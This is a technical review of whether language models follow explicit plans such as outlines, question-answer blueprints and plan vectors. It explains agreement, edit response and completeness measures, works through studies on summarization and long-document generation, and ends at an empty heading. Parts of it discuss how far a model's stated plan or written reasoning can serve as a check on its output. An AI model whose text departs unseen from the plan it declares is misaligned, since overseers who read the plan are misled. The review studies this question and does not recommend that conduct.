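# Do language models follow their explicit plans? Outlines, plan tokens and plan embeddings compared with the text generated

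## What an explicit plan is and what following it means

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some systems also use an explicit plan, a separate object that exists before the text and that the system's designers intend to determine part of it. The plan may be an outline for a report, a list of questions that a summary should answer, a code for the kind of sentence to come, or a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the content of a whole paragraph. The model may make the plan itself, or a person or another program may supply it.

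Whether the text follows the plan matters because people act as if it does. Someone who finds nothing wrong with an outline expects the document to follow it, and an editor who deletes a line expects the matching passage to disappear. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the same expectation in grading and medicine. If a teacher adjusts one score in a rubric, or a doctor corrects one item in a diagnostic checklist, the final decision should change too. If the plan does not control the text, reading the plan is a weaker safeguard than it looks, and editing it may be wasted effort.

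### How a model writes, and where the plan enters

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of a word. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to what is already there and starts over. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

p(text | input) = p(token 1 | input) × p(token 2 | input, token 1) × p(token 3 | input, tokens 1 and 2) × …

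This formula does not require the model to have determined how the text will end. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) gives this as one reason engineers add a planning stage.

Each layer of a language model computes a new vector for each token, called a hidden state, from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The top layer's hidden state yields the probabilities for the next token. Hidden states can also hold information about tokens further ahead. Wyatt and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-J-6B, an older open model, in which simple predictors recovered tokens two or three places ahead from a single hidden state in the middle layers. In their survey, they take this as proof that the model plans. That seems too strong, since predicting three tokens ahead is far from planning the order of a report's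 sections. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which the model must encode a future token early and that encoding must influence the text that comes before the token. By that test a small model, Gemma-2-2B, planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others. Internal planning is not an explicit plan, because nobody can read it on the page, but it may occur alongside an explicit plan and need not match it.

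The simplest way to give a model an explicit plan is as ordinary text. The outline sits in the context between the request and the report, and the model reads it like any other text. A plan can also be a special token, an extra vocabulary item whose vector the model learns in training. Such a token might stand for "a sentence that gives an example". A third option is a vector that the system feeds directly into the network. Wyatt and colleagues list several ways to do this. The system can turn the plan into a "soft prompt" (vectors that take the places where token vectors would stand), pass it through small modules added to an otherwise frozen model, or attach it to every token's hidden state at every layer.

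Where a plan enters the model affects what people can check. A person can read and edit an outline, but a vector is unreadable and can only be changed by replacing it with another vector. Part of a plan can also be lost before it reaches the model. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) studied image generators that work from a written plan, one of which reads only the first 77 tokens of its instructions. When they cut that generator's plans to 75 tokens, 272 of 286 images were byte-for-byte identical to those made from the full plans.

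### Two routes from input to text

Adding a plan splits generation into two stages, which in the notation of probability look like this:

p(plan, text | input) = p(plan | input) × p(text | input, plan)

The left-hand factor is the planner and the right-hand one is the generator, though a single model often does both jobs. The detail to notice is that the input appears in the generator's factor too. The generator sees the plan *and* the original request, so there are two routes by which the input can shape the text:

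input → plan → text

input → text

The lower, direct route gives the generator information that the plan leaves out. *Plan-then-Generate* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2021) describes PlanGen, a system that turns tables of facts into sentences. For a table about the film *Kids in Love*, a plan might be "Name → Role → Title", and the sentence that fits it is "Alma Jodorowsky played Evelyn in Kids in Love." The plan fixes which facts appear and in what order, but the generator still needs the table to get the actress's name. However, the direct route can also carry the decisions that the plan is meant to make.

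In causal analysis, a mediator is a variable that lies between a cause and its effect, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) explains in its survey of methods for studying what happens inside networks. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied the idea to gender bias in language models, with neurons and other internal components as mediators. In this report, the mediator is the plan. The indirect effect is the part of the input's influence on the text that passes through the plan, and the direct effect is the rest.

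A plan and a text can agree closely even if the generator ignores the plan, so that p(text | input, plan) = p(text | input). Suppose that reports of a certain kind put either the methods or the results first, and almost always the methods. The planner and the generator have both learned this convention. The planner lists methods first 95% of the time, and the generator independently writes methods first 95% of the time. The plan and the text will then match in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases, although the plan has no influence on the text. Somov and colleagues make the same general point about models' written reasoning, where a match between the reasoning and the answer does not show that the answer depends on the reasoning.

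A model's output can partly match a plan the model never received. Su and colleagues scored how closely the order of facts in PlanGen's sentences matched a reference plan, on a scale from 0 to 100 that counts shared short runs of items. A version that never received any plan, in training or in use, scored 43.9. The corresponding version given the reference plan scored 75.6, so the plan improved the match substantially. *From Plan to Action* (2026) also found traces of the standard plan's phases in the behaviour of software agents that had received no plan.

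### Agreement and edit response

Agreement is how far the generated text matches the plan when nobody has interfered with either. To measure it, one needs a procedure that reads off from the finished text whatever the plan was supposed to fix, such as the order of the sections. Then

agreement = share of texts in which that feature has the form the plan gives it

When a plan has many items, researchers can give a graded score for how closely the text follows it, instead of a yes or no. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), for instance, compares each generated chapter with its chapter plan and reports an average score of 73.1% for the opening chapter and 65.4% for the next. A plan made of vectors has no items to check, so researchers encode the text as vectors and compare those with the plan. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) re-encoded its finished texts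 and found that 98% were closer to their own plan than to another sample's plan.

Edit response is how often the text changes as an edit to the plan implies, beyond how often it would have taken that form without the edit. The input stays fixed, someone changes the plan, and the generator runs again:

edit response = p(text has the new form | input, edited plan) − p(text has the new form | input, original plan)

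Xu and colleagues used this same difference for images. When they changed the colour of an object in the plan, BAGEL, a model that generates both text and images, produced the new colour 67 percentage points more often than under the unedited plan. When they changed a count from two to five, the gain was 10 points. A single system can thus follow one part of its plan closely and another hardly at all, so an edit response applies only to the kind of edit tested.

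In an invented example that compares the two measures, a model writes 100 reports, each from its own outline. The experimenter then swaps two items in every outline and has the model write the reports again.

| Order of sections in the report (invented figures) | Original outline | Outline with two items swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90 | 60 |
| Swapped order | 5 | 30 |
| Neither | 5 | 10 |

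Agreement is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The swapped order appears in 30 reports after the edit and would have appeared in 5 without it, so the edit response is 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points.

Given the 90% figure, someone who reads an unedited outline from this system can expect to predict the order correctly nine times in ten, at least for similar requests. The figure does not show that the outline produced the order, because two stages that never communicate reached 90.5% above.

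The 25-point difference supports a causal claim. Only the outline differed between the columns, so, leaving aside chance variation between runs, the outline's order has some effect on the report's order. But the effect is weak. An editor who swaps two items in the outline gets the new order in 30 reports and the old one in 60. The swap also reduced the number of reports in the old order by 30 but increased the number in the new order by only 25. The other five ended up in neither order, so the swap seems to have disrupted their order rather than made them follow the new outline.

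Deleting a plan is not enough to test whether a model follows it, because the model may do the same thing by default. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows this with an agent doing customer-service tasks. The agent chose to look up record A first in 90.9% of cases when its plan put A first, in 84.9% with no plan, and in 0.3% when the plan put record B first. Deleting the A-first plan changed the rate by 6 points, while replacing it with the B-first plan changed it by more than 90. For an edit to be informative, the edited plan must specify something the model would not do by default.

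The opposite risk is that the text changes for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the edit, since any alteration to the context can shift a model's output. A placebo plan, which is empty, generic or reworded, guards against this by separating the effect of the plan's content from the effect of having a plan, or of changing it at all. Xu and colleagues found that replacing BAGEL's plans with filler of matched length lowered image scores by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2, whereas the model's own plans raised them by 0.40, so the gain did not come merely from having extra words. Rewording did have an effect, however. A paraphrase that kept the meaning lowered BAGEL's success with colours by 10 points and that of another generator, T2I-R1, by 37 points. In the invented example, merely rewording the outlines might also have changed the order of some reports, and the experimenter would want to know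 how many before crediting all 25 points to the swap. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses a shuffled "sham" plan as its control for software agents.

An oracle plan is extracted from the human-written text and helps to locate errors by showing what the generator does when the plan is right. The full version of PlanGen scored 62.3 against the reference plan when it worked from its own predicted plan, and 80.3 when it was given the reference plan. The lower score combines two possible errors, since the planner's order may differ from the human writer's and the generator may not have followed the planner's order. With the oracle plan, only the generator's errors and measurement errors remain. The measurement errors are not negligible, because human graders gave even the reference sentences only 1.75 out of 2 for following the plans that Su and colleagues had extracted from them.

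### Completeness

A text can follow every line of its plan and still contain something important that the plan never mentioned. Completeness is the extent to which the plan includes the decisions the model has already made about the text when it starts writing. Testing completeness requires examining the model's hidden states, usually with a probe, a small predictor trained to read some property from them.

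Suppose, to extend the invented example, that about half of the reports close with a recommendation and that no outline mentions one. The experimenter takes the hidden state at the last token before the report begins and trains a probe to predict whether a recommendation will come. A good prediction alone would prove little, because the outline might have given the recommendation away indirectly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a way to take the outline into account. They train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden state, and subtract. With the plan as the baseline this becomes

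completeness gap = score of a probe on plan and hidden state − score of a probe on the plan alone

If the probe predicts correctly 58% of the time from the outline alone and 80% from the outline and hidden state together, the gap is 22 points, and the plan is incomplete with respect to recommendations. A gap of zero would mean that this probe found nothing in the hidden state that it could not get from the plan. Training separate probes on the hidden state and the plan and comparing their scores would not measure this gap. A hidden state might contain only what the plan leaves out, and it would then score worse than the plan even though everything in it was new.

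Any such figure may partly reflect what the request already predicts. If the user asked for "advice to the board", the recommendation was predictable from the request alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, meaning what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, meaning what the full input could predict. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies of language models and calculated a floor from the input text alone. Some of their claims survived, but others were largely explained by the text. In the invented case, if a probe on the request and the outline together reached 78%, only 2 of the 22 points could be attributed to the hidden state. The model computes the hidden state from the request and the outline, so it cannot contain anything that they do not jointly determine. But it can put the information in a form that a simple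 probe can use, and Hewitt and colleagues set out to measure this *usable* information.

The other caution is that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers perform an activation intervention, in which they replace or shift a hidden state while the model is running and see whether the output changes. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) changed the activations of chosen components during arithmetic problems and measured how the probabilities of the possible results changed. In the example, the experimenter would push the hidden state towards the pattern typical of reports with a recommendation. If more reports then ended with one, there would be a much stronger case that the decision had already been made and was missing from the outline.

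### Source accuracy and quality

The word "faithful" causes confusion here because much of the literature uses it for something other than following a plan. In research on summaries, it usually means that the source document supports the text. The labelling guide in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) counts a summary as faithful if it reports the document's main claim at full strength, even when the claim is false. Su and colleagues also use "faithfulness" for consistency with the table, and they use "accuracy" for following the plan, so a reader who goes by the labels alone could mistake one result for the other.

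A text can follow its plan less well and still be about as accurate and fluent. Human graders scored 200 examples on a scale from 0 to 2, once with PlanGen's predicted plans and once with the same plans in random order. With the shuffled plans, scores for following the plan dropped from 1.74 to 1.55, while consistency with the table went from 1.79 to 1.78 and fluency stayed at 1.75. A summary could also follow its plan but be inaccurate, for example by answering every planned question in the planned order with invented facts.

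Plan following should also be measured separately from quality. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) has evaluators judge only whether the agent carried out its declared plan, regardless of how good the plan was or whether the task succeeded. Otherwise a high score might mean only that the model did well by ignoring a bad plan. Automatic quality scores can even penalize a model for following its plan. When Su and colleagues shuffled PlanGen's predicted plans, the overlap between its sentences and the human-written references fell from 49.1 to 40.8 on the 100-point BLEU scale, surely in part because the sentences now presented the facts in the shuffled order. A generator that ignored the shuffled plans and kept to the usual order would probably have scored better.

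## Question-and-answer plans for summaries

A list of questions is a convenient plan for a summary because a reader can check each item by looking for its answer in the text. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) trained models to write a list of questions and answers, which they called a blueprint, before writing the summary. The models are small and dated, but the study is a good first case because it measured agreement between plans and summaries both automatically and with human readers, and also edited the plans.

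The idea of a blueprint comes from Questions under Discussion, a linguistic theory in which every statement in a text is the answer to an unspoken question. A blueprint lists those questions in the order their answers should appear in the text.

### Extracting a plan from a finished summary

A model needs example plans to learn to plan, but summarization datasets contain only documents and their summaries. Narayan and colleagues therefore derived plans from the human-written summaries. A program marked every noun phrase and name in a summary as a possible answer, and a separate model wrote a question for each. One short summary about the Shelby Mustang sports car produced 18 question-answer pairs, many of them near-duplicates.

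Three filters then shortened the list. The first discarded any question if answering it did not give the answer it was paired with. For example, "What was the final year that Shelby American built the Mustang?" was paired with 1970, but the right answer was 1968. The second filter split the summary into short statements and, for each one, kept only the question whose answer came last, since writers tend to put new information at the end. The third picked the question-and-answer pair that shared the most words with the summary, crossed those words out, and repeated this until no overlap remained.

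Four pairs remained. They cover who built the car in 1969 and 1970, when Shelby American built it, when the fifth generation of the Ford Mustang appeared, and what the revived Shelby was. None covers the summary's opening statement, that the Shelby Mustang is a high-performance variant of the Ford Mustang. The plan also puts the question about Ford before the one about Shelby American's years, reversing the summary's order, probably because the word "Ford" also occurs earlier, in "Ford Mustang". So even the training plans had gaps, which could have taught a model to write things that its plan did not mention.

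### What the model can see as it writes

Narayan and colleagues built their main versions from LongT5, a model with 3 billion parameters. The versions differ in what the model has in view when it writes the summary:

end-to-end: p(summary | source, questions, answers)

multi-task: p(summary | source, answers)

iterative: p(next sentence | source, earlier sentences, questions and answers for this sentence)

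The end-to-end model writes the entire blueprint and then the summary. The multi-task model writes only the answers before the summary. In a separate run, it writes questions to match those answers, so a reader gets a full blueprint even though the model never saw the questions while writing the summary. The iterative model writes a few question-answer pairs, then the corresponding sentence, then the next few pairs. It can see earlier sentences but not earlier pairs. All three models also see the source, so each can draw on it directly when writing the summary, without going through the plan.

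### Checking summaries against their plans

The automatic measure of agreement, which Narayan and colleagues call grounding, turns the plan into a reading test. A question-answering model reads the summary and tries to answer each of the plan's questions from it. The program then compares the words of that answer with the words of the plan's own answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

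Precision is the share of the extracted words that belong to the plan's answer, and recall is the share of the words in the plan's answer that the model extracted. If the plan's answer is "1965 to 1968" and the model extracts only "1965", precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. The grounding score is the average F1 over all questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Three annotators also compared plans and summaries for 100 examples from each of three datasets. For each question-answer pair, they decided whether the summary mentioned it and, if so, whether the summary contradicted it. They then rated how much information in the summary was not in the plan, from 1 (none) to 3 (a lot).

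In the AQuaMuSe dataset, the model answers a search query from several web pages. In WikiCatSum, it writes the opening of a Wikipedia article from web pages, and in SummScreen, it summarizes a television episode from the transcript.

| Dataset and model | Grounding score | Pairs absent (%) | Pairs contradicted (%) | New information (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe, end-to-end | 69.5 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.79 |
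| AQuaMuSe, multi-task | 52.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 2.06 |
| AQuaMuSe, iterative | 69.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.77 |
| WikiCatSum, end-to-end | 82.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.74 |
| WikiCatSum, multi-task | 62.1 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 1.91 |
| WikiCatSum, iterative | 80.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.90 |
| SummScreen, end-to-end | 54.5 | 26.6 | 5.3 | 1.76 |
| SummScreen, multi-task | 21.2 | 63.0 | 8.7 | 2.60 |
| SummScreen, iterative | 70.8 | 12.0 | 2.8 | 1.53 |

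The multi-task model scores lowest everywhere, as expected, because it writes without seeing the questions and an answer on its own is ambiguous. In a summary of a crime episode, it included the words "Jackpot's pretzels", the name of a restaurant, but made the restaurant the killer. This kind of mistake may explain why annotators found so many contradictions on AQuaMuSe. The questions may also be part of the problem, because the model wrote them in a separate run and they may not match how the summary used the answers.

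The end-to-end model scores about as well as the iterative one except on SummScreen, where its score drops to 54.5. Television plots need long plans, averaging 28 question-and-answer pairs. A reference plan and summary together run to about 598 words, but the model could write at most 512 tokens. A long plan therefore left little or no room for the summary, which is consistent with the finding that most failures were missing pairs and few were contradictions. The iterative model avoids this problem by planning one sentence at a time. Narayan and colleagues conclude that its summaries are the best grounded across the datasets, but on WikiCatSum the end-to-end model did better on all three human measures.

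The automatic grounding score is much stricter than the annotators. On AQuaMuSe, annotators found fault with roughly a tenth of the end-to-end model's question-answer pairs, while the grounding score was 30 points below perfect. F1 penalizes harmless rewording, and the question-answering model also makes mistakes, so the score is better for comparing models than for estimating how much of a plan the text follows.

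It also lacks a baseline, because nobody tested the predicted plans against summaries written without a plan. The closest substitute is a test that used questions taken from the human-written summaries. On that test, a LongT5 model that did not plan scored 39.2 on AQuaMuSe, 23.0 on WikiCatSum and 7.6 on SummScreen. Even without a plan, two texts about the same web pages will answer many of the same questions, at least on AQuaMuSe, where the summaries copy much of their wording from the source.

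### Editing the questions

Narayan and colleagues give two examples of editing a plan. In one, a user had asked how an Old English Bulldog differs from an English Bulldog. The end-to-end model planned a garbled question about a breed that was "no longer extinct", followed by a question about a different breed. An editor corrected the first question and replaced the second with one about what the dog was bred for, adding the answer, "Fighting in public arenas". Both changes appeared in the new summary. For the second, the model only had to copy the answer from the plan.

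In the other example, a user asked where in the world Hinduism is usually found. The plan had nine pairs on the religion's names, roots and history, but none on where people practise it. When an editor deleted part of the plan, the summary shrank from four sentences to one. The remaining sentence includes the phrase "widely practiced in the Indian subcontinent", which is the only part of the summary that answers the user's question and matches nothing in the plan, before or after the edit.

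In a larger test, a program deleted every plan item that the source document could not support, and the models then wrote new summaries. Another model judged whether the source supported each sentence of the summaries. On WikiCatSum, the end-to-end model's score for source accuracy rose from 60.6 to 64.4. All three models improved on all three datasets, though by less than two points on AQuaMuSe. But the summaries lost some content. On WikiCatSum, the end-to-end model's score for answering questions drawn from the human-written summary fell from 19.2 to 17.7.

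An average over whole summaries cannot show whether the unsupported facts disappeared along with their questions. Suppose a summary has five sentences and the source supports three of them, for a score of 60%. The program deletes the question behind one of the unsupported sentences. If that sentence disappears, the source supports three of the remaining four, and the score rises to 75%. The score would also be 75% if that sentence stayed and the other unsupported one disappeared instead.

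Another experiment by Narayan and colleagues supports this concern. They made the iterative model write each sentence from a single question-answer pair, without checking whether the source could answer the question. Source accuracy on SummScreen rose from 20.8 to 24.8, compared with 24.1 when the program deleted the unanswerable questions. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant on any dataset. Simpler sentences contain fewer claims that could be wrong, so part of the gain from deleting questions may come from shortening the plan. A proper control would delete the same number of answerable questions.

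The annotators' ratings also leave some doubt about whether the model dropped the content deleted from its plans. On SummScreen, they found more new information in the iterative model's summaries after the deletions (1.89) than before (1.53). Some deleted facts may have stayed in the summaries and counted as new because they were no longer in the plan, but the model could equally have filled the gaps with other material. On WikiCatSum, the rating went down.

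### Following single facts through an edit

In *Text-Blueprint*, Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023) built a website where users can edit a blueprint and see the new summary. They also published several plans and summaries from before and after an edit, so readers can check in those cases whether a fact deleted from the plan is gone from the summary. For users who want to add questions, they trained a version of the model on plans without answers, because people who ask a question seldom know the answer.

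In the plan for a summary about Cersei Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*, the editor deleted the questions about who wrote the books, how rich her family is and when she first appeared. The new summary omitted the family's wealth and the year of her first appearance but kept the author's name. For a summary of an American law protecting eagles, the editor deleted the questions about the $100,000 fine and the law's reference number. The new summary omitted the fine but kept the number. In both cases, the fact that remained was in the opening sentence, which the new summary repeated word for word. The edited plans still included the questions of who plays Cersei and what the eagle law is, which the old opening sentences answered. It looks as if a fact can remain after its question is deleted when it shares a sentence with something still in the plan.

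Editing a plan can also remove facts that the edit didn't target. In a summary about the Statue of Liberty, the editor replaced a question about Gustave Eiffel's contribution with one about how the statue got to New York. The new summary dropped the sentence about Eiffel and mentioned the journey, though not the means of transport. But it also lost a clause about a French marshal presenting the statue to the American ambassador, although neither plan had a question about him. A score for the whole summary would count this loss as an effect of the edit too. Huot and colleagues left a systematic evaluation of human edits to future work.

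The models in *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) summarize scientific papers for lay readers from a plan in which each question calls for an explanation. A parser classifies each explanation as background, comparison, elaboration or explanation in a narrower sense. Liu and colleagues removed all questions of one type from the plan and measured how much of the summary still consisted of that type. On SciNews, a dataset of science news, explanations in the narrow sense fell from 7.1% of the summary to 1.7% when their questions were removed, and comparisons fell from 2.2% to 0.2% when theirs were.

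These responses are large, and the model does not seem to be falling back on what it would write without a plan. When the same base model, Mistral-7B, was trained to summarize without plans, the four types combined made up 13.6% of its summaries. The shares that remained after each type was deleted from the plan add up to only 4.1%. The likely reason is that the plans in the training data had a question for every explanation in the reference summary, so a missing question reliably meant a missing explanation. The customer-service agent in the previous section, which behaved much the same without its plan, had no such pattern in its training. However, Liu and colleagues counted categories rather than particular facts, and they did not report whether the other types of explanation also shrank, so it is unclear how precise the effect was.

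A formula can give the correct result after someone changes a score in a rubric, but not the correct prose after an edit. A stricter test would therefore need people or another model to search for each deleted fact in both versions.

### Plans unlike those in training

Edited plans may also be harder to follow because they are unlike any in the model's training data. PlanGen, the table-to-text system, followed shuffled plans less accurately than the ones it had predicted, and Su and colleagues suggest this was because the shuffled plans contained patterns that were rare or absent in training. In their example, about a football game, the plan put the opponent first and the winning team last. PlanGen started in its usual way, with "The Colonials defeated Texas Western", and then followed the plan by adding "by George Washington Colonials" at the end, so the winners appear twice.

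The explanation is plausible, but Su and colleagues did not test it, for example by training a version on more varied orders. Some orders are also awkward in English, whatever the model was trained on. People writing such captions would rarely use the construction needed to name the loser first and the winner last.

Su and colleagues' attempt to make PlanGen follow plans more closely can also be interpreted in two ways. Late in training, they added a reward for sentences whose order matched the plan and whose wording matched the human-written reference. With the reference plan as input, the match in order rose by 4.7 points, which they take as a sign of better adherence to the plan. But the same reward also raised the score of the version that received no plan, by 5.1 points, so much of what the model learned from it may have been which orders human writers prefer. This would help with ordinary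 plans but not with shuffled ones, and might even make shuffled plans harder to follow.

### When the plan is wrong

Narayan and colleagues count it as an advantage that a wrong plan leads to a wrong summary, since a reader can then trace a mistake to its origin. But this also means that the better a model follows its plan, the more of the plan's errors end up in the text. An example is the additional two-stage system they built, which first wrote a plan and then used the plan and source together to write the summary. On WikiCatSum, it followed its plans almost as well as the end-to-end model did, scoring 79.5 for grounding against 82.9. However, its plans were much less like the reference plans (24.3 against 45.4 on a measure of overlapping word sequences), and its source accuracy was lower (49.7 against 60.6).

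Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) report this problem as their main finding in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*. They trained Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to summarize short stories and television episodes. They tried question-and-answer plans, plans that list the main events in short sentences, and a mixture of both. In the end-to-end version, the model wrote the plan and then the summary. In the multi-task version, the model practised planning during training but, unlike in the version by Narayan and colleagues, wrote its summaries with no plan in view, not even a list of answers.

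Two of the researchers then read five of the short stories and checked the summaries claim by claim. The stories supported 75.3% of the claims in summaries generated without a plan.

| Type of plan | Plan points in the summary, plan in view (%) | Plan points in the summary, no plan in view (%) | Source accuracy, plan in view (%) | Source accuracy, no plan in view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 70.0 | 14.0 | 68.0 | 78.4 |
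| Main events | 91.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Events with questions and answers | 97.8 | 64.8 | 71.3 | 77.4 |

With only five stories, differences of a few points mean little, but the larger gaps are informative. The third column gives the baseline that the earlier study lacked. Summaries written without a plan in view contained 72% of the points in the model's separately written list of events. Any decent summary will mention the main events, so the plan accounts for much less of the 92% in the second column than it seems to. For detailed questions, which are harder to match by accident, the figure without a plan in view was 14%.

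High agreement did not make the summaries more accurate. According to Grenander and colleagues, the plans contained invented details about as often as the summaries did. The arithmetic is simple if one sorts the claims in a summary by where they came from:

accuracy of summary = share of claims from plan × accuracy of those claims + share of other claims × accuracy of those claims

If the model is no more accurate when it plans than when it writes, drawing more of the summary from the plan does not make the summary more accurate. Close agreement between plan and summary can even be a bad sign. Some summaries from the model that used question-and-answer plans nearly copied the plan, but that model's summaries covered only 37% of the stories' key events, compared with 47% for the model that never planned.

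Planning did improve Liu and colleagues' results on SciNews. An automatic measure of accuracy to the source rose from 64.1 without planning to 72.3 with their own question plans and 72.4 with their re-implementation of the multi-task blueprint. Their model was about twice the size of Phi-3.5-mini, and its source texts were scientific papers. The plans may have been easier to get right because a paper usually states its findings outright, while a reader has to piece a plot together from scattered scenes and dialogue. The measures also differ, and Grenander and colleagues found that automatic scores for source accuracy contradicted each other.

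To see how much bad plans hurt the summaries, Grenander and colleagues replaced the small model's event plans with oracle plans, which Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model, had written from the human-written summaries. Those summaries supported 98% of the 115 plan points checked. With the oracle plans, the small model's source accuracy rose from 74.1% to 84.6%, and its coverage of key events rose from 43% to 74%. Coverage probably improved partly because a ready-made plan left the model room for a longer summary. Even with these nearly faultless plans, about 15% of the claims had no support in the story. The researchers noticed that the model tended to follow the plan for a while and then start making things up.

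## Outlines for stories and long documents

A question-and-answer plan guides a paragraph or two, but an outline for a novel or a design document may have to guide thousands of words. If each section is 150 words long, more than 13,000 words separate the ninetieth section from an outline at the top of the context. Some outline items must also appear at particular places in the text. One line of an outline leaves most of a section undecided, which makes it harder to tell whether the section followed it.

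### Required events at fixed positions

*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can put required content in the right places in a very long text. The prompt supplies the whole plan. One prompt asks for a 100-floor skyscraper, with at least 150 words on each floor. A single instruction puts a small art gallery on floor 11, a range instruction assigns floors 32 to 39 to a company's headquarters, and a periodic instruction requires a sky garden every 15 floors, starting at floor 30. Other prompts ask for a year of diary entries, a year of menus or a city divided into blocks. The short version of each task calls for about 16,000 tokens of output and the long version about 32,000.

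Each prompt contains five single instructions, one range instruction and one periodic instruction, but the scoring counts each place where an instruction applies as a separate check. In the skyscraper example, 13 of the 18 checks come from two instructions, eight from the one about the headquarters and five from the one about the sky gardens. Another model, Llama 3.3-70B, labels each check yes or no based on the relevant section. Its labels matched human labels in all 300 cases that Wu and colleagues examined.

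The completion rate is the share of sections that the model wrote at all. Two further scores measure how well it followed the instructions:

STIC-1 = instructions carried out / instructions that apply to the sections the model wrote

STIC-2 = instructions carried out / all instructions

Suppose a three-floor building needs a coffee shop and a reception desk on floor 1 and a washroom on every floor. The model describes only two floors, with a coffee shop and a washroom on the first and a washroom on the second. The completion rate is 2/3. Four instructions apply to those two floors, and the model follows three, so STIC-1 is 3/4. STIC-2 is 3/5 because it also counts the instruction for a washroom on floor 3.

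| Model | Completion rate, 16K / 32K (%) | STIC-1, 16K / 32K (%) | STIC-2, 16K / 32K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0 / – | 34.8 / – | 33.4 / – |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 / – | 42.9 / – | 24.4 / – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3 / 63.1 | 34.4 / 43.3 | 29.2 / 26.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 94.3 / 66.2 | 29.7 / 34.4 | 27.1 / 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5 / 77.6 | 23.4 / 28.9 | 22.0 / 20.6 |
| Phi-3.5 8x7B | 26.9 / 7.4 | 46.4 / 62.9 | 11.3 / 6.0 |

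The two GPT models have no results at 32K because they could not produce outputs that long. All the tested models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The design is still useful because Wu and colleagues assigned the positions at random. A model that ignored the plan would rarely put an art gallery on floor 11, so most such successes must come from following the plan. Generic items such as offices are an exception, since a skyscraper would have them on many floors anyway.

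Wu and colleagues found that STIC-1 was higher in the long version for every model they tested at both lengths. Where STIC-2 fell, the immediate cause was therefore that models left more of the document unwritten. Some wrote only the sections that had special instructions, some stopped early, and GPT-4o tended to offer a few sample sections instead of the whole document. The higher STIC-1 scores don't mean that models follow a plan better in longer texts, because a model that stops early has written only the sections closest to the plan, where following it is probably easiest. Wu and colleagues take the lower STIC-2 scores as a sign that models struggle to keep following instructions over longer texts, and they found that accuracy dropped as a text went on, especially beyond about 4,000 tokens.

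The final ranking multiplies STIC-2 by the completion rate, which penalizes unwritten sections twice. In this ranking, Llama 3.1 8B comes above Qwen2 72B at 32K, although Qwen2 carried out slightly more of the instructions.

Models did best on single instructions, slightly worse on ranges and much worse on periodic ones. With a periodic instruction, the model has to work out the positions, so some failures may be counting mistakes. Testing a prompt that lists floors 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 would show how many failures come from counting.

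Wu and colleagues also reordered the types of instruction and had GPT-4 rewrite the request to generate the text. Mistral-7B's completion rate, which measures how much it wrote, fell from 81.8% to 62.3%. Its STIC-2 score, which measures how many of the instructions it carried out, fell only from 17.4% to 16.3%.

### One pass or section by section

*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares "direct" with "plan-based" generation. The model receives a plan in both settings, so the comparison measures the effect of dividing up the work rather than of having a plan. Qwen2.5-72B made this oracle plan by summarizing each section of a human-written paper, blog post or Wikipedia article in four or five sentences. In the direct setting, the model gets all the summaries and writes the document in one go. In the plan-based setting, it writes one section at a time, using that section's summary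 and the text so far.

GPT-4o's overall score on research papers, the only type of document in this comparison, rose from 61 to 82 out of 100 when it wrote section by section. The overall score is the average of three scores. The one for following the plan, assigned by a judge model, rose from 82 to 87, the one for avoiding repetition fell from 82 to 66, and the one for reaching the requested length rose from 21 to 93. Length therefore accounts for the whole improvement in the overall score. None of the nine models gained more than six points for following the plan.

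The score of 82 for GPT-4o's direct texts is suspicious. Their length score of 21 means they were about a fifth as long as requested. The original papers average 4,754 words and their plans 1,038, so if the requested length was that of the original papers, GPT-4o's texts were about as long as the plans. They can hardly have developed the points in the plans, yet they scored almost as well as texts more than four times as long.

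Wu and colleagues tested the judge by replacing sections of Qwen2.5-72B's papers with sections from other generated texts. With 90% of the sections replaced, the score for following the plan fell from 88 to 52. They take this as evidence that the judge notices the damage, and it does, but if the wrong sections had scored zero, the result would have been about 9. The average score x of a replacement section follows from

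0.1 × 88 + 0.9 × x = 52

which gives x = 48. The same calculation with half the sections replaced gives 50. A few replacements may have suited the plan by chance, but it seems that the bottom of this scale is in practice nearer 50 than 0.

### Outlines that models write themselves

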